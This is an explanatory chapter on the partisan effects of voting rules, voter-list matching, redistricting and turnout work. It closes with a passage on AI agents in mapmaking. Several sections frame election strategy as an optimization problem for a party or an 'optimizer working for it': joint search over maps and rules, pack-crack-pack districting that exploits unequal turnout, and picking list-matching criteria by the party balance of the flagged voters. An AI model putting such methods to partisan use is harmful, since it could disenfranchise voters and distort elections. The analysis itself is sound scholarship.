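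## Registration, identification and other voting rules

Voting rules affect whether people can vote and how much trouble it takes. The parties fight hard over these rules. Republicans mostly favour identification requirements and removing outdated registrations, while Democrats mostly favour mail voting and automatic registration. Most studies find that the rules shift far fewer votes between the parties than either side expects.

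### A formula for a rule's partisan effect

Grimmer and Hersh explain this with three numbers: the size of the *targeted group* (the people whose voting a rule could affect), the *turnout effect* (the change, in percentage points, in the share of that group who vote), and the group's partisan balance.

Suppose Democrats win a state by 51% to 49%, and the Republican legislature then makes voting harder for 4% of eligible voters. Turnout in that group falls by 3 points, and 60% of the group votes Democratic. With a million eligible voters, the rule targets 40,000 people and deters 1,200 of them, 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans. The Republicans gain a net 240 votes. In general,

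net votes = eligible voters × size of group × turnout effect × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of the group that supports the party losing votes. Here that is 1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 240. The factor 2s − 1 is the same one that determines the value of a campaign contact.

To find the change in a party's vote share, Grimmer and Hersh calculate this fraction twice, with and without the rule:

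party's share = [p × t × s + (1 − p) × u × r] / [p × t + (1 − p) × u]

Here p is the targeted group's share of eligible voters, t is its turnout and s is its support for the party. Everyone else has turnout u and support r. In the example, the Democratic share falls from 51% to 50.989% if all one million people would otherwise vote. If only half would, it falls about twice as much, by roughly 0.02 points, and the Democrats still win easily.

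A rule would have to be extreme to move the result by a full point. Suppose half of all eligible voters normally vote, and everyone outside the targeted group splits evenly between the parties. If the group is entirely Democratic and makes up 2.5% of eligible voters, its turnout would have to fall from 50% to about 10%. If it makes up 25%, its turnout would have to fall from 50% to 44.8%. Real groups of that size are much more mixed. About a third of the renters who voted in 2020, for example, chose Donald Trump. A rule that raised turnout among renters by two points would add only 0.19 points to the Democratic share.

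As with campaign contacts, the formula uses the party balance of the whole group. If a rule mainly deterred the Democrats within a mixed group, the effect would be larger than the formula estimates.

### Identification laws

Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons studied strict identification laws nationwide from 2008 to 2018 and found no effect on turnout. Grimmer and Hersh compared changes in statewide turnout from 2004 to 2018 between states that adopted strict photo identification and states that did not. They estimated a rise of 0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1, which is consistent with no effect. A 2017 study had reported large effects, but Grimmer, Hersh and others showed that its results were unreliable.

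Statewide averages can hide an effect on the few people who lack identification. *The durable differential deterrent effects of strict photo identification laws* (Grimmer and Yoder, 2021) examines this effect in North Carolina, where a photo identification law was in force for the March 2016 primary but was suspended before the November election. The study matched the 3% of voters who lacked identification with similar voters who had it. The law lowered turnout among voters without identification by 0.7 percentage points in the primary. These voters were still 2.6 points less likely than the matched voters to vote in November 2016 and 1.7 points less likely in 2018. Some may not have known that they no longer needed identification, but the study cannot establish why they didn't vote.

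Even the largest of these effects changes few votes. A 2.6-point drop in turnout among 3% of voters means 780 fewer votes per million voters. Of the North Carolina voters without matching identification, 57.5% were registered Democrats and 19.2% Republicans, so if party registration is a fair guide to how they vote, the Democrats' net loss is about 300 votes per million voters.

Zhang (2022), in *Questioning Questions in the Law of Democracy*, explains why studies of whole electorates find that identification requirements have little effect. Evidence from lawsuits suggests that more than 99% of registered people who vote regularly have the required identification. Many other eligible citizens lack it, but most of them are not registered, so studies of turnout among registered voters leave them out. Zhang adds that these studies cannot detect an effect smaller than about two points, which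 is enough to decide many elections. Zhang has worked as a lawyer on several of these lawsuits, but the argument about statistical precision does not depend on that.

### Mail voting, registration, queues and polling places

Universal mail voting, in which the state sends every registered voter a ballot, reaches far more people than an identification law. California, Utah and Washington introduced it county by county, so researchers could compare counties that had adopted it with those that had not yet. *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share* (Thompson, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for elections from 1996 to 2018 and found that turnout rose by about two percentage points, with no clear gain for either party. *The participatory and partisan impacts of mandatory vote-by-mail* (Barber and Holbein, 2020) reached the same conclusion from more than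 40 million voting records in Washington and Utah. A later California study, described in Caltech's *Universal Voting-By-Mail Increases Voter Turnout for Both Major Parties*, found a rise in turnout of three to four points and no advantage for Democrats.

Mail voting could have a small partisan effect. Thompson and colleagues estimate a Democratic gain of 0.7 points across all three states but a Democratic loss of 1.2 points in California alone. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that mail voting might still help Democrats in very close races. A legislator seeking party advantage would therefore not know whether to support mail voting. These studies measure what happens when a state starts mailing ballots to everyone, but taking them away from people used to voting by mail could have a different effect.

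Automatic re-registration has one of the largest measured effects on turnout. Orange County, California, updates the registration of people who move within the county, but only if they moved more than 90 days before the election. The political scientist Seo-Young Silvia Kim compared movers on either side of that cutoff and found that re-registration raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points. There were about 100,000 such movers, so the policy produced about 5,800 extra votes. But movers were 52% Republican, about the same as everyone else, so Republicans gained a net of about 230 votes.

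Arizona's rule on ballots cast in the wrong precinct also had a small effect, but in this case because it affected few voters. The state rejected these ballots entirely, including the votes for statewide offices. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee*, a lawyer for the Republican National Committee told the justices that losing the rule would put the party "at a competitive disadvantage relative to Democrats". In 2016, 3,800 people had their ballots rejected under the rule, out of about 618,000 who voted in person on Election Day. Using those voters' race to estimate their party preferences, Grimmer and Hersh calculated a net Republican gain of 177 votes, in a state Trump won by more than 90,000. Even if the white voters among them had been as Democratic as Black voters, the gain would have been 1,596 votes.

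The political scientist Stephen Pettigrew estimates that each hour a person spends waiting to vote lowers their turnout in later elections by about one percentage point. *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* uses this estimate to calculate that turnout would rise by about 0.17 points if extra poll workers cut the average wait by ten minutes, which would be a large improvement.

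Moving polling places can have a larger effect. Los Angeles County merged many precincts for California's 2003 recall election, which changed the polling place for some voters but not others. Henry Brady and John McNulty found in *Turning Out to Vote* (2011) that turnout at the polls fell by 3.03 points among people whose polling place had changed, while absentee voting rose by 1.18 points, for a net loss of 1.85 points. They found no sign that officials had moved more Democrats than Republicans, but the change deterred Democrats more. They thought the partisan effect of moves like these would decide only about one in 200 contested House races, but that someone who moved polling places on a larger scale to help one side could affect results.

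| Rule | People affected | Turnout effect among them | Estimated net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo identification, North Carolina | 3% of voters | −0.7 to −2.6 points | Republicans, up to about 300 votes per million voters |
| Universal mail voting, three states | All registered voters | About +2 points | Unclear |
| Automatic re-registration, Orange County | 100,000 movers | +5.8 points | Republicans, about 230 votes |
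| Rejecting out-of-precinct ballots, Arizona | 3,800 voters | All lose their vote | Republicans, about 177 votes |
| Restoring voting rights after a felony conviction | About 2% of eligible voters nationally | About +10 points | Republicans in 19 states, Democrats in 29 |

Grimmer and Hersh also calculated the last row. The largest shifts they found were 2,934 votes towards Republicans in Arizona and 9,261 towards Democrats in Virginia. They also estimated the effect of six reforms adopted together in Mississippi and could not tell which party would gain.

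### Do campaigns hide the effects?

A common objection is that restrictive laws would have large effects if campaigns did not work to offset them. In this account, a new identification law angers the voters it threatens, and campaigns and activists help those voters get to the polls, a response called *countermobilization*. If countermobilization is strong, a study that finds no change in turnout has measured the combined effect of the law and the response.

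Grimmer and Hersh reply that the campaigns' response is too small. Cantoni and Pons found that after a state adopted an identification law, the share of non-white people who reported hearing from a campaign rose by 4.1 points relative to white people. Grimmer and Hersh applied this increase to Hispanic voters in Arizona in 2020, assuming that every extra contact was a face-to-face conversation, which raises turnout by about 4 points. They estimated 958 extra Democratic votes and 337 extra Republican votes. Joe Biden won the state by just under 10,500 votes. To account for that margin, each extra contact would have had to raise the chance of voting by about 45 points.

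They also tested whether identification laws reduced turnout more in states where campaigns were less active. The effect in presidential swing states was almost the same as elsewhere, but the standard error on that difference was at least one point, so the test could not rule out a hidden effect of a point or two.

Anger does not seem to explain the missing effect either. Nicholas Valentino and Fabian Neuner ran an experiment in which people read an article saying that identification laws would keep Black people from voting. At Grimmer and Hersh's request, Neuner reanalysed the data looking only at whether people intended to vote, and found that the article had no effect, even among Democrats. Overall, the evidence makes a large hidden effect unlikely but leaves a small one possible.

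### Race and party

A rule can reduce one racial group's share of the electorate without helping the party that group opposes. Grimmer and Hersh imagine a policy that lowers turnout by 10 points among Americans with below-median incomes and no bachelor's degree. Based on 2020 data, Black Americans' share of the electorate would fall from 10.9% to 10.3%. The Republican share of the vote would also fall, from 46.8% to 46.5%, because most voters in the affected group are white and lean Republican.

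Courts and citizens can therefore object to a rule even if it has no partisan effect. In an *Amicus Curiae Brief*, Grimmer (2022) told a North Carolina court that identification laws like the state's measurably reduce turnout and disproportionately affect minority voters. This is consistent with Grimmer's view that such laws rarely change who wins. The net figure of 240 votes in the first example leaves out most of the harm, because the rule stops 1,200 people from voting.

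Zhang argues that even the number of lost votes is too narrow a measure, because it leaves out people who spent time and money getting identification and then voted, as well as unregistered people who gave up on registering. Zhang also thinks researchers call a two-point effect small because they compare it with the effects of age, education and everything else that influences turnout. It is fairly large compared with the effects of other election laws, such as registration deadlines.

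### The turnout dispute after *Shelby County*

From 1965, the Voting Rights Act required places with a history of racial discrimination in voting, mostly in the South, to get federal approval, called *preclearance*, before changing their election procedures. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed preclearance, and the requirement lapsed. Many states and counties could suddenly change several rules at once, so researchers can use the decision to test whether small effects add up.

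Komisarchik and White (2025), in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, compared about 900 formerly covered counties with the rest of the country from 2008 to 2020. Formerly covered states became 44 percentage points more likely to have a photo identification law than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Formerly covered counties also seem to have removed more people from the voter rolls, though that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Black–white turnout gap in these counties widened by only an estimated 0.7 points relative to other counties, with a standard error of 0.8. Black turnout rose in both groups of counties, and the Democratic share of the vote did not fall.

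Kevin Morris and Michael Miller reached a different conclusion, summarized in University at Buffalo's *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (2025). They used nearly a billion voter file records and extended the comparison to 2022. The gap between white and non-white turnout grew almost everywhere after 2012, but on average it grew twice as fast in counties formerly covered by preclearance. They estimate that by 2022, discriminatory policies that preclearance might have blocked had reduced the number of ballots cast nationwide by hundreds of thousands.

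According to Komisarchik and White, the two studies' results differ mainly because they average counties differently. Komisarchik and White give more weight to counties with more Black residents, while Morris and Miller's main analysis counts every county equally. Suppose the gap between white and Black turnout widens by 3 points in four small counties with 5,000 eligible Black voters each and stays the same in a large one with 180,000. The gap widens by an average of 2.4 points if every county counts equally, but by only 0.3 points if counties are weighted by their number of eligible Black voters. Morris and Miller ran a weighted analysis in an earlier version of their paper, and its estimates were similar to Komisarchik and White's.

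Weighting is better for estimating how many votes the decision cost, and it reduces errors in small counties, where guessing a voter's race from name and neighbourhood works worst. Morris and Miller's result can still be true of the places it describes. They found weaker effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where officials worked to keep voting easy, and stronger ones in mostly Republican counties and in places where the federal government had previously blocked a change. A weighted national average could miss harm in those last two groups. Komisarchik and White also saw signs of a wider gap in 2020 but were reluctant to draw conclusions from a single pandemic election. They note that even a small shift could matter in a very close race where voting divides along racial lines.

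### When voting rules have decided elections

Voting rules can sharply reduce registration, as they did in Southern states after Reconstruction. In 1896, in the median Louisiana parish (equivalent to a county), Black residents were 54% of eligible voters. About 88% of Black men and 85% of white men were registered. The state's 1898 constitution introduced poll taxes and residency requirements, with a "grandfather clause" that exempted white men. By 1900, 1% of Black men and 57% of white men were registered.

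Grimmer and Hersh imagine an election in that parish in which everyone votes along racial lines and turnout follows registration. In 1896, the candidate Black voters preferred wins with 55% of the vote. In 1900, the same candidate gets less than 2%. All three numbers in the formula were extreme, because the targeted group was half the electorate, its members voted alike, and almost none of them could still vote. Officials achieved this by singling people out by race and using violence, as well as through the rules themselves.

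Current rules on election timing and recounts could also change results. Moving local elections to the same day as federal ones greatly increases turnout and could change who wins, although many of these contests are officially nonpartisan. A recount starts with a known, tiny margin and a known set of disputed ballots, so a decision about which ballots to count can decide the result even if it affects very few people. Both campaigns can also estimate whom each decision would help. Hersh told Tufts that with elections this close, "there are incentives to change laws in the moment".

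### Matching voter lists by computer

States have to keep their voter lists up to date as people move, die or lose the right to vote. According to *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025), this routine work has become a political fight. Some advocacy groups treat removals as disenfranchisement, while others say the lists are full of errors.

Much of the work consists of matching, in which a program compares the voter list with another list, such as driver's licence records, to find entries that seem to describe the same person. The program may require every field to match exactly or accept near matches above some score, and either choice produces mistakes. Georgia's "exact match" law could put a registration on hold because of a typing error or a different spelling of the same name. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of matching methods, cites research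 showing that the law could mostly affect non-white voters.

Loose matching can make the opposite error, treating different people as the same person because they share a name and date of birth. Suppose two states each have 500 registered voters called Maria Garcia, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years. There are 250,000 possible pairs and about 21,900 birth dates, so about 11 pairs would match by chance.

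The Interstate Crosscheck program, run from Kansas, matched state voter lists by name and birth date to find people registered in more than one state. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Sharad Goel and co-authors estimated that at most about one in 4,000 voters voted twice in 2012. They also estimated that if states had removed the older registration in each match, they could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote they prevented.

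A Wisconsin study directly measured errors in identifying voters who have moved. State officials flagged registrants whose records suggested a new address, mailed them a postcard and marked those who did not reply in special poll books. *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors* (Morse, Huber and colleagues, 2021) used the poll books to count how many of these people then voted at their old address. At least 4% did, and minority registrants were twice as likely as white registrants to do so. The true error rate is probably higher, because the count misses people who had not moved but did not vote.

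Ohio's removals before the 2024 election seem to have been more accurate. *Measuring Mistakes* counted people who had to register again with the same name and address, and found a statewide rate well below 4%. But the rate was 7% in Warren and 9% in Girard, so a low statewide average can hide errors concentrated in a few towns.

Such errors could still shift only a modest number of votes. If a state flagged 100,000 people as having moved and 4% had not, 4,000 eligible voters would be at risk. If all of them lost their vote and 60% supported the same party, that party would lose a net 800 votes. The loss would be smaller in practice, because many would re-register or, in states that allow it, fix the problem on Election Day.

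Citizenship checks can fail even when they identify the right person, because the record may be out of date. Social Security records, for example, may still list people as noncitizens after they have naturalized. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked those records to SAVE, a service that agencies use to verify immigration status, and let states run their whole voter lists through it. Texas checked more than 18 million registrations and in October 2025 reported 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one in 6,600. When real cases are this rare, even a very accurate check can flag mostly citizens. A check that was wrong about only one citizen in 10,000 would flag about 1,800 citizens in a list of that size, equal to two-thirds of the number Texas reported. Any federal list of eligible voters, like the ones President Trump ordered in March 2026, would face the same problem.

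Many states let one voter challenge another's registration, and private activists use programs such as EagleAI to find registrations to contest by comparing voter rolls with other records. Many of these challenges concern addresses, as in Wisconsin. Errors are likely to be more common when nobody has sent the voter a postcard first.

List matching gives an optimizer more information than most voting rules do. A legislature that tightens an identification law cannot see exactly whom it will deter, but a matching program produces a list of names, and in many states the voter file shows each person's party. Someone could try several matching criteria and compare the party balance of the resulting lists before choosing one. Officials can check the criteria with the Wisconsin method, which involves flagging people without removing them, seeing who votes at the old address and comparing error rates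 between groups.

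## Searching maps, turnout and rules together

Most voting rules shift only a few hundred votes per million, and a party that draws a map with thin margins can lose many of those seats in a bad year. A party, or an optimizer working for it, might do better with a *joint search*, which chooses several measures together, such as district maps and voting rules, to serve one electoral objective.

### The joint problem

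The party chooses a plan P, a turnout budget b divided among the districts, a ballot layout l and a set of voting rules r:

```
choose       P, b, l, r
to maximize  the probability that seats >= M
where        seats = number of districts d in which
             v_d(P) + t_d(b) + o_d(l) + q_d(r) + swing > 50
subject to   P, l and r are lawful, and total cost <= B
```

Here v_d(P) is the party's expected two-party vote share in district d under the plan. The next three terms are the points that turnout work, ballot layout and voting rules add in that district. Nobody knows the swing until the election. M is the number of seats in a majority, and B is the money available.

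Computing power is not the main obstacle to searching maps, turnout and rules together. A map search such as short bursts needs only a score for each plan, and that score can account for turnout and voting rules. If a legislature can adopt or reject each of six reforms, there are 64 possible packages, and a program could run a separate map search for each one.

The map that wins the most seats on average may not be the most likely to win a majority. In the earlier ten-district example, ten districts at 55% won slightly more seats on average than the more cautious plans when good and bad years were equally likely. But that plan keeps a majority only about 89% of the time, while eight districts at 63.75% keep it more than 99.9% of the time. Bouton, Genicot and colleagues (2023) note in *Pack-Crack-Pack* that a mapmaker who wants only a majority should build several equally strong districts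 and give up on the rest. Aiming only for a majority suits a state legislature. A party drawing one state's House districts cannot secure a national majority by itself, so it has more reason to maximize its expected number of seats.

### When levers add and when they interact

Within one district, the vote gains from different methods mostly add up. If turnout work gains 300 net votes and a favourable ballot position gains 200, the party gains about 500. Seat gains do not add up this way, because those 500 votes would win a district the party would otherwise have lost by 400 but not one it would have lost by 40,000. The map determines which districts are close, so it also determines how many seats the other methods can gain.

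Suppose turnout work adds half a point in every district of the ten-district state. This raises the expected number of seats by about 0.2 under the plan with ten districts at 55%, and by about 0.001 under the plan with eight districts at 63.75%.

Turnout work can also change which map is best. If the party expects to lose half a point from its 55%, nine districts at 58.9% win 8.84 seats on average, and ten equal districts win 8.70. If turnout work can recover the half point, the ten-district plan becomes slightly better, with 8.94 seats against 8.88. A party that chose its map without considering turnout would pick the nine-district plan and win only 0.06 fewer seats on average.

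Voting rules can interact more directly. If two reforms would bring the same people to the polls, adding their separate effects counts those people twice. Grimmer and Hersh also describe how one reform could strengthen another, since people with felony convictions may be more likely to use their restored voting rights if the state also mails them a ballot.

A map could change turnout too, if people vote more in close districts. Bouton and colleagues tested this with precincts whose districts changed after the 2020 census. They ruled out a turnout gain of more than half a percentage point when a district moves from a 60–40 split to an even one. Other studies have found somewhat larger effects, including a two-point rise after redistricting reforms in Pennsylvania and Ohio.

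### How many seats a small shift can win

The sum in the joint problem gives a simple approximation of the number of seats gained. If the other levers add x points of vote share in every district, the party gains the districts where it would otherwise have received between 50 − x and 50% of the vote. These are the districts it would have lost by up to 2x points, because moving one point of vote share changes the margin by two.

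There are usually few very close races. Grimmer and Hersh report that only about 10% of contested races decided by less than ten points are decided by less than one point. The table applies that pattern to a hypothetical legislature of 100 districts. The party loses ten districts by less than ten points, with the margins spread evenly, and wins or loses the others by more. The last column uses a separate assumption, that swings have a standard deviation of four points.

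| Shift in vote share | Net extra votes needed in a district with 300,000 voters | Seats gained out of 100 | Chance of winning a district that would otherwise be even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 600 | 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.5 points | 3,000 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 points | 12,000 | 4 | 69% |

A gain of 0.2 seats means one extra seat in about one election out of five. A half-point shift in every district would also have gained a party few seats in the real 2018 House elections. Nine of the 435 districts had a margin below 1%, and the party would have gained only those of the nine that it had lost.

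Even the smallest shift takes considerable work. In a general election, door-to-door canvassing produces eight or nine extra voters per 1,000 people on the list. If 90% of those extra voters support the campaign, the net gain is about seven votes, so a net gain of 600 votes requires a list of almost 90,000 people. A net gain of 3,000 would require about 440,000, and the average House district has about 760,000 residents, including children and opponents. Campaigns can contact the same people repeatedly, but they cannot do that everywhere.

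A party therefore gains most by concentrating on the few districts that could decide a majority. In November 2026, 5,000 votes across six states would have changed control of six legislative chambers. But nobody could have known beforehand exactly which votes those would be, so a campaign has to spread its money over every district that might be close.

### Maps that exploit unequal turnout

Maps and turnout also interact because districts must have equal populations but not equal numbers of voters. Measuring turnout as a share of all residents, including children and noncitizens, Bouton and colleagues report that it is below 30% in a quarter of precincts and above 55% in another quarter.

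In a hypothetical state with three districts of 100,000 residents each, a mapmaker working for Party A has six blocks of 50,000 residents to combine in pairs.

| Block | Party its residents support | Turnout | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 60% | 30,000 |
| 2 | A | 20% | 10,000 |
| 3 | A | 20% | 10,000 |
| 4 | B | 40% | 20,000 |
| 5 | B | 80% | 40,000 |
| 6 | B | 80% | 40,000 |

A mapmaker favoring Party A would pair blocks 5 and 6, since either would outvote any A block. That leaves one B block and three A blocks. If the mapmaker pairs block 1 with 2 and block 3 with 4, Party A wins the first district and loses the second by 10,000 votes to 20,000. Pairing block 2 with 3 and block 1 with 4 instead lets Party A win both, the second by 30,000 to 20,000. The two plans look the same when measured by residents, but the second gives Party A two of the three seats with a third of the vote.

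This strategy gives *Pack-Crack-Pack* its name. The mapmaker packs high-turnout opponents where their votes are wasted, and packs low-turnout supporters in a safe district where high-turnout opponents cannot outvote them. The remaining districts mix higher-turnout supporters with lower-turnout opponents. In a model where the mapmaker knows each group's party and turnout but not the coming swing, Bouton and colleagues prove that the plan with the most expected seats follows this pattern, though it need not include all three kinds of district. Packing supporters keeps them out of close districts, so it may be better not to pack them if a small change in vote share would greatly improve the odds in a close district.

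Mapmakers already seem to do this. Bouton and colleagues cite Texas's 23rd congressional district, where a court found that the state's mapmakers in 2011 had consciously replaced active Hispanic voters with ones who seldom voted, to strengthen the district's Anglo voters. To look for a wider pattern, they collected the congressional maps that each party proposed in 25 states after the 2020 census. Both parties faced the same geography and laws, so differences between their proposals should reflect their aims.

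The researchers focused on precincts along district borders, which are the easiest to move, and compared those with similar party registration. The theory implies that Democrats should put low-turnout precincts in safer Democratic districts than Republicans would. The results fit this prediction, but the pattern was modest. For every ten-point increase in turnout, the gap in Democratic vote share between the two parties' districts fell by 0.65 points, or by 1.12 points along borders that did not follow county lines. Across all precincts, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from zero.

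A second test reassigned border precincts at random to see whether either party had missed a chance to improve its expected seat total. Along borders that did not follow county lines, 0.5% of the changes to the Democrats' own maps would have raised their expected total by at least 0.01 seats, compared with 12% of the changes to the Republicans' maps. Republicans would have gained at least that much from 5% of the changes to their own maps and 12% of the changes to the Democrats' maps.

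When Bouton and colleagues left turnout out of these calculations and used only party registration, just 33% of the changes that seemed to help a party by at least 0.01 seats still did so once they put turnout back. A real mapmaker who started considering turnout would not necessarily make a gain of that size, because anyone who scores a plan by adding up past votes, as the map searches described earlier do, already counts high-turnout precincts more heavily. The error arises only for someone who averages precincts by population.

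The value of such changes also depends on how large swings are assumed to be. Bouton and colleagues, who estimated swings from only four presidential elections in each state, calculate that an extra 0.65 points would raise the chance of winning an even district by 13 percentage points. With the four-point standard deviation used above, the same shift would raise it by about 6.5 percentage points.

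### Election control as a computing problem

Computer scientists have studied combined strategies more abstractly. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of *election control*, which asks whether someone who can add or remove candidates or voters can make a chosen candidate win. They hoped to protect elections by finding voting systems in which it is NP-hard to determine whether such control is possible.

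For almost two decades, researchers examined one kind of control at a time. In *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) combined five kinds: adding candidates, deleting candidates, adding voters, deleting voters and bribing voters to change their ballots. They asked whether some combination, within a separate limit on each kind, makes the preferred candidate the only winner.

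For example, suppose Baker leads Adams by 50 votes to 45. Adams's side can add three Adams voters, or bring in a third candidate who would take four votes from Baker. Either action alone leaves Baker ahead, 50 to 48 or 46 to 45. If Adams's side does both, Adams wins 48 to 46.

Faliszewski and colleagues found that a program can plan even these combined attacks in polynomial time for several voting systems. Giving the attacker one shared budget instead of five separate limits does not make the problem much harder, because the program can try each way of dividing the budget. For example, there are only 11 ways to split ten actions between two kinds of control. They also found a voting system in which each kind of control is easy to plan alone but the combination is NP-hard.

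Other voting systems, such as the Schulze method, are hard to attack from the start. Under Schulze, voters rank the candidates, and the winner depends on comparisons between pairs. *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) reports that every combination of these attacks is NP-hard except one, in which the attacker adds and deletes candidates to stop someone from winning.

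As with maps, NP-hardness offers limited protection because it concerns only the worst case. The theory also assumes the attacker has more information than any real election would provide. The program receives every voter's full ranking of the candidates, including the rankings of people who might be added. In practice, a campaign has only support scores, and a legislature has rough estimates of how groups vote.

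*The Cost of Failure* (Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne, 2026) applies the theory to a party that cannot change the districts but can choose where its candidates run. When each district has one winner, the problem is easy. The program checks which districts each candidate can win, then matches candidates to those districts. Suppose Ana can win in district 1 or 2, Ben only in 1, and Carla in 2 or 3. The program places Ben in 1, Ana in 2 and Carla in 3. It can also find the cheapest assignment if some moves cost more than others.

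The problem becomes NP-hard under ordinary plurality voting if two of the party's candidates can win in the same district. Whether one candidate wins then depends on which others the party places there, so the program can no longer evaluate candidates separately. The problem remains manageable when there are few districts. In this model, however, two candidates can both win a plurality contest only by tying for first place, so the hardness result has little relevance to American House races.

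For those races, the difficulty is predicting which candidates would win in which districts. Lauren Boebert, a Republican in the House, moved to another Colorado district in 2024 and won. The Australian politician Kristina Keneally switched districts in 2022 and lost. Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne cite Keneally's defeat as evidence that judging the odds in a new district can be hard, and their method assumes that judgment has already been made.

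### Six reforms in Mississippi

The largest obstacle to a joint search is measuring each choice's effect. Grimmer and Hersh show this with a thought experiment in which Mississippi adopts six reforms that make voting easier. They use the 2020 election, in which about 1.3 million people voted and Donald Trump won 58.4% of the two-party vote. They take the reforms' effects on turnout from earlier studies and assume that no two reforms would bring in the same person.

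| Reform | Estimated extra voters | Estimated net gain in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter waits at polling places | 1,468 | Democrats, 693 |
| Registration on Election Day | 15,015 | Democrats, 2,215 |
| Preregistration for young people | 4,825 | Democrats, 712 |
| No photo identification requirement | 2,361 to 4,250 | Democrats, 904 to 1,628 |
| Voting rights after a felony conviction | 21,818 | Democrats, 9,008 |
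| Mail voting without an excuse | 47,001 | Between 40,117 for Republicans and 13,609 for Democrats |

The package would raise turnout by just over four points. Grimmer and Hersh's totals for its partisan effect range from 26,585 extra votes for Republicans to 25,985 for Democrats, though the Democratic figures in the table add up to 27,865. Trump won the state by more than 200,000 votes, so none of these shifts would have changed the result.

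Mail voting accounts for almost the whole range. The Republican figure applies Thompson and colleagues' estimate for California alone, and the Democratic figure uses their estimate for all three states. Neither fits Mississippi well. If the reform worked only by bringing in new voters, about 93% of them would have to vote Republican to produce a net Republican gain of 40,117 votes.

An optimizer working for Democrats could leave out mail voting and adopt the other five reforms, which add up to about 14,000 net votes, or less than one point of vote share. That total also depends on uncertain estimates. The figure for restoring voting rights falls from about 9,000 to 4,000 when calculated from surveys of men without a college education instead of party registration in Florida. The estimate for Election Day registration is consistent with anything from roughly 47,000 fewer voters to 76,000 more.

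The effects of real packages of rules have been no easier to measure. The Cost of Voting Index combines many rules into one number that is higher where voting is harder. After the *Shelby County* decision, the formerly covered states' average score on it rose from 0.34 to 0.65. Grimmer and Hersh estimate that overall turnout in those states rose by 0.6 points relative to other states, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.9. That range is too wide for a party to tell whether a package of rules gave it a half-point advantage.

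### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

Searching more options makes this problem worse. Every estimate is partly a real effect and partly error, and the option with the highest estimate probably has a favourable error. Its estimated gain will therefore be too large on average, even if each estimate was unbiased before the search.

Suppose a party considers 20 rules, none of which helps it, and estimates each rule's effect with a standard error of one point. On average, the rule that looks best will appear to be worth 1.9 points. With 100 rules, it will appear to be worth 2.5 points.

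Packages can add these errors together. If the party considers ten useless rules and adopts every one with a favourable estimate, it will adopt five on average. Their estimated gains will total about four points, enough to seem decisive in many districts, but the true gain will be zero.

If the rules do have real effects, the party can correct for this by shrinking its estimates. When true effects are centred on zero with a standard deviation of T, and estimates have a standard error of E, the part of an estimated gain that the party should expect to be real is

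T² / (T² + E²)

If T is 0.1 points and E is one point, the answer is about 1%, so an estimated gain of 1.9 points implies a true gain of about 0.02 points. An optimizer that skipped this step would favor the rules that researchers had measured least accurately, since those have the most extreme estimates.

This problem affects maps less because election offices have counted past votes almost exactly. But a search through thousands of plans will still favour those that happen to suit the elections used to score them. A party can check its chosen plan against an election the search did not use, and a campaign can retest its best message on a new random group of voters, but a legislature usually has no second test before it passes a law.

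### Slow feedback and opposing parties

After the law passes, a party can gather evidence of its effect only at elections. Suppose swings have a standard deviation of four points and the party wants to measure a half-point gain with a standard error of a quarter of a point. The standard error of an average over n elections is 4/√n, so the party would need 256 elections, or 512 years at one election every two years. Comparing many counties or states at once is much faster, but the comparison of states with and without strict identification laws still had a standard error of about one point of turnout.

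Combinations are even harder to test. Two options for each of the four levers give 16 combinations, and a state can use only one at a time. Turnout work is easier to test because a campaign can contact a random half of its list and learn from a single election. The data for a joint search are therefore good on contacts and on past votes within a map, but there is very little on how rules or ballot layouts would change the effects of contact or the votes cast.

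Opponents also adapt, at different speeds. The extra campaigning they do after a new voter identification law appears too small to matter, but in 2012 the two presidential campaigns raised turnout among their own supporters by almost the same amount. California redrew its House map in response to Texas redrawing its own. A party that loses control of the map can still move its candidates, a response that Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne study.

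Both parties can also see which districts are close and will spend their money there. In the hypothetical legislature above, a half-point shift wins one seat in 100. If the opposing party recovers 0.4 points in the same districts, the net shift is 0.1 points, and the expected gain falls to a fifth of a seat.

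## What AI agents add to the search

Besides computing power, a joint search requires collecting election returns, writing code, reading statutes and drafting bills. AI agents can now do part of this work.

### Map software and language-model agents

Press reports often use "AI" for software that contains no language model. For example, *AI Is Already In the Redistricting Fight* (Wang, 2026), a TIME article, compares map-sampling algorithms with ChatGPT and describes them as trained on millions of random maps. Programs that use ReCom or sequential Monte Carlo do not learn from maps this way. They produce the random maps themselves by dividing territory at random under fixed rules.

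A *language-model agent* runs on the kind of model behind ChatGPT. It can write and run code, look up data, read statutes and draft legal text. It could install and run a map sampler as a research assistant would, replacing some of the assistant's work but still relying on the sampler.

Paul Mitchell, the demographer who drew California's 2025 congressional map, told Wang that he drew it himself, using AI as a guide. Redrawing a state usually takes up to six months, partly because mapmakers consult many local leaders, but California's map took three weeks. Mitchell said AI is useful for reviewing drafts. For example, it might show that a draft has fewer Democratic districts than it could, or that it splits 60 cities when 90% of computer-drawn maps split only 34. Both examples compare a draft with computer-drawn maps, so the "AI" was probably sampling software. Mitchell still had to ask party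 leaders what they were comfortable with, and he said nobody can just tell an AI to draw the perfect map.

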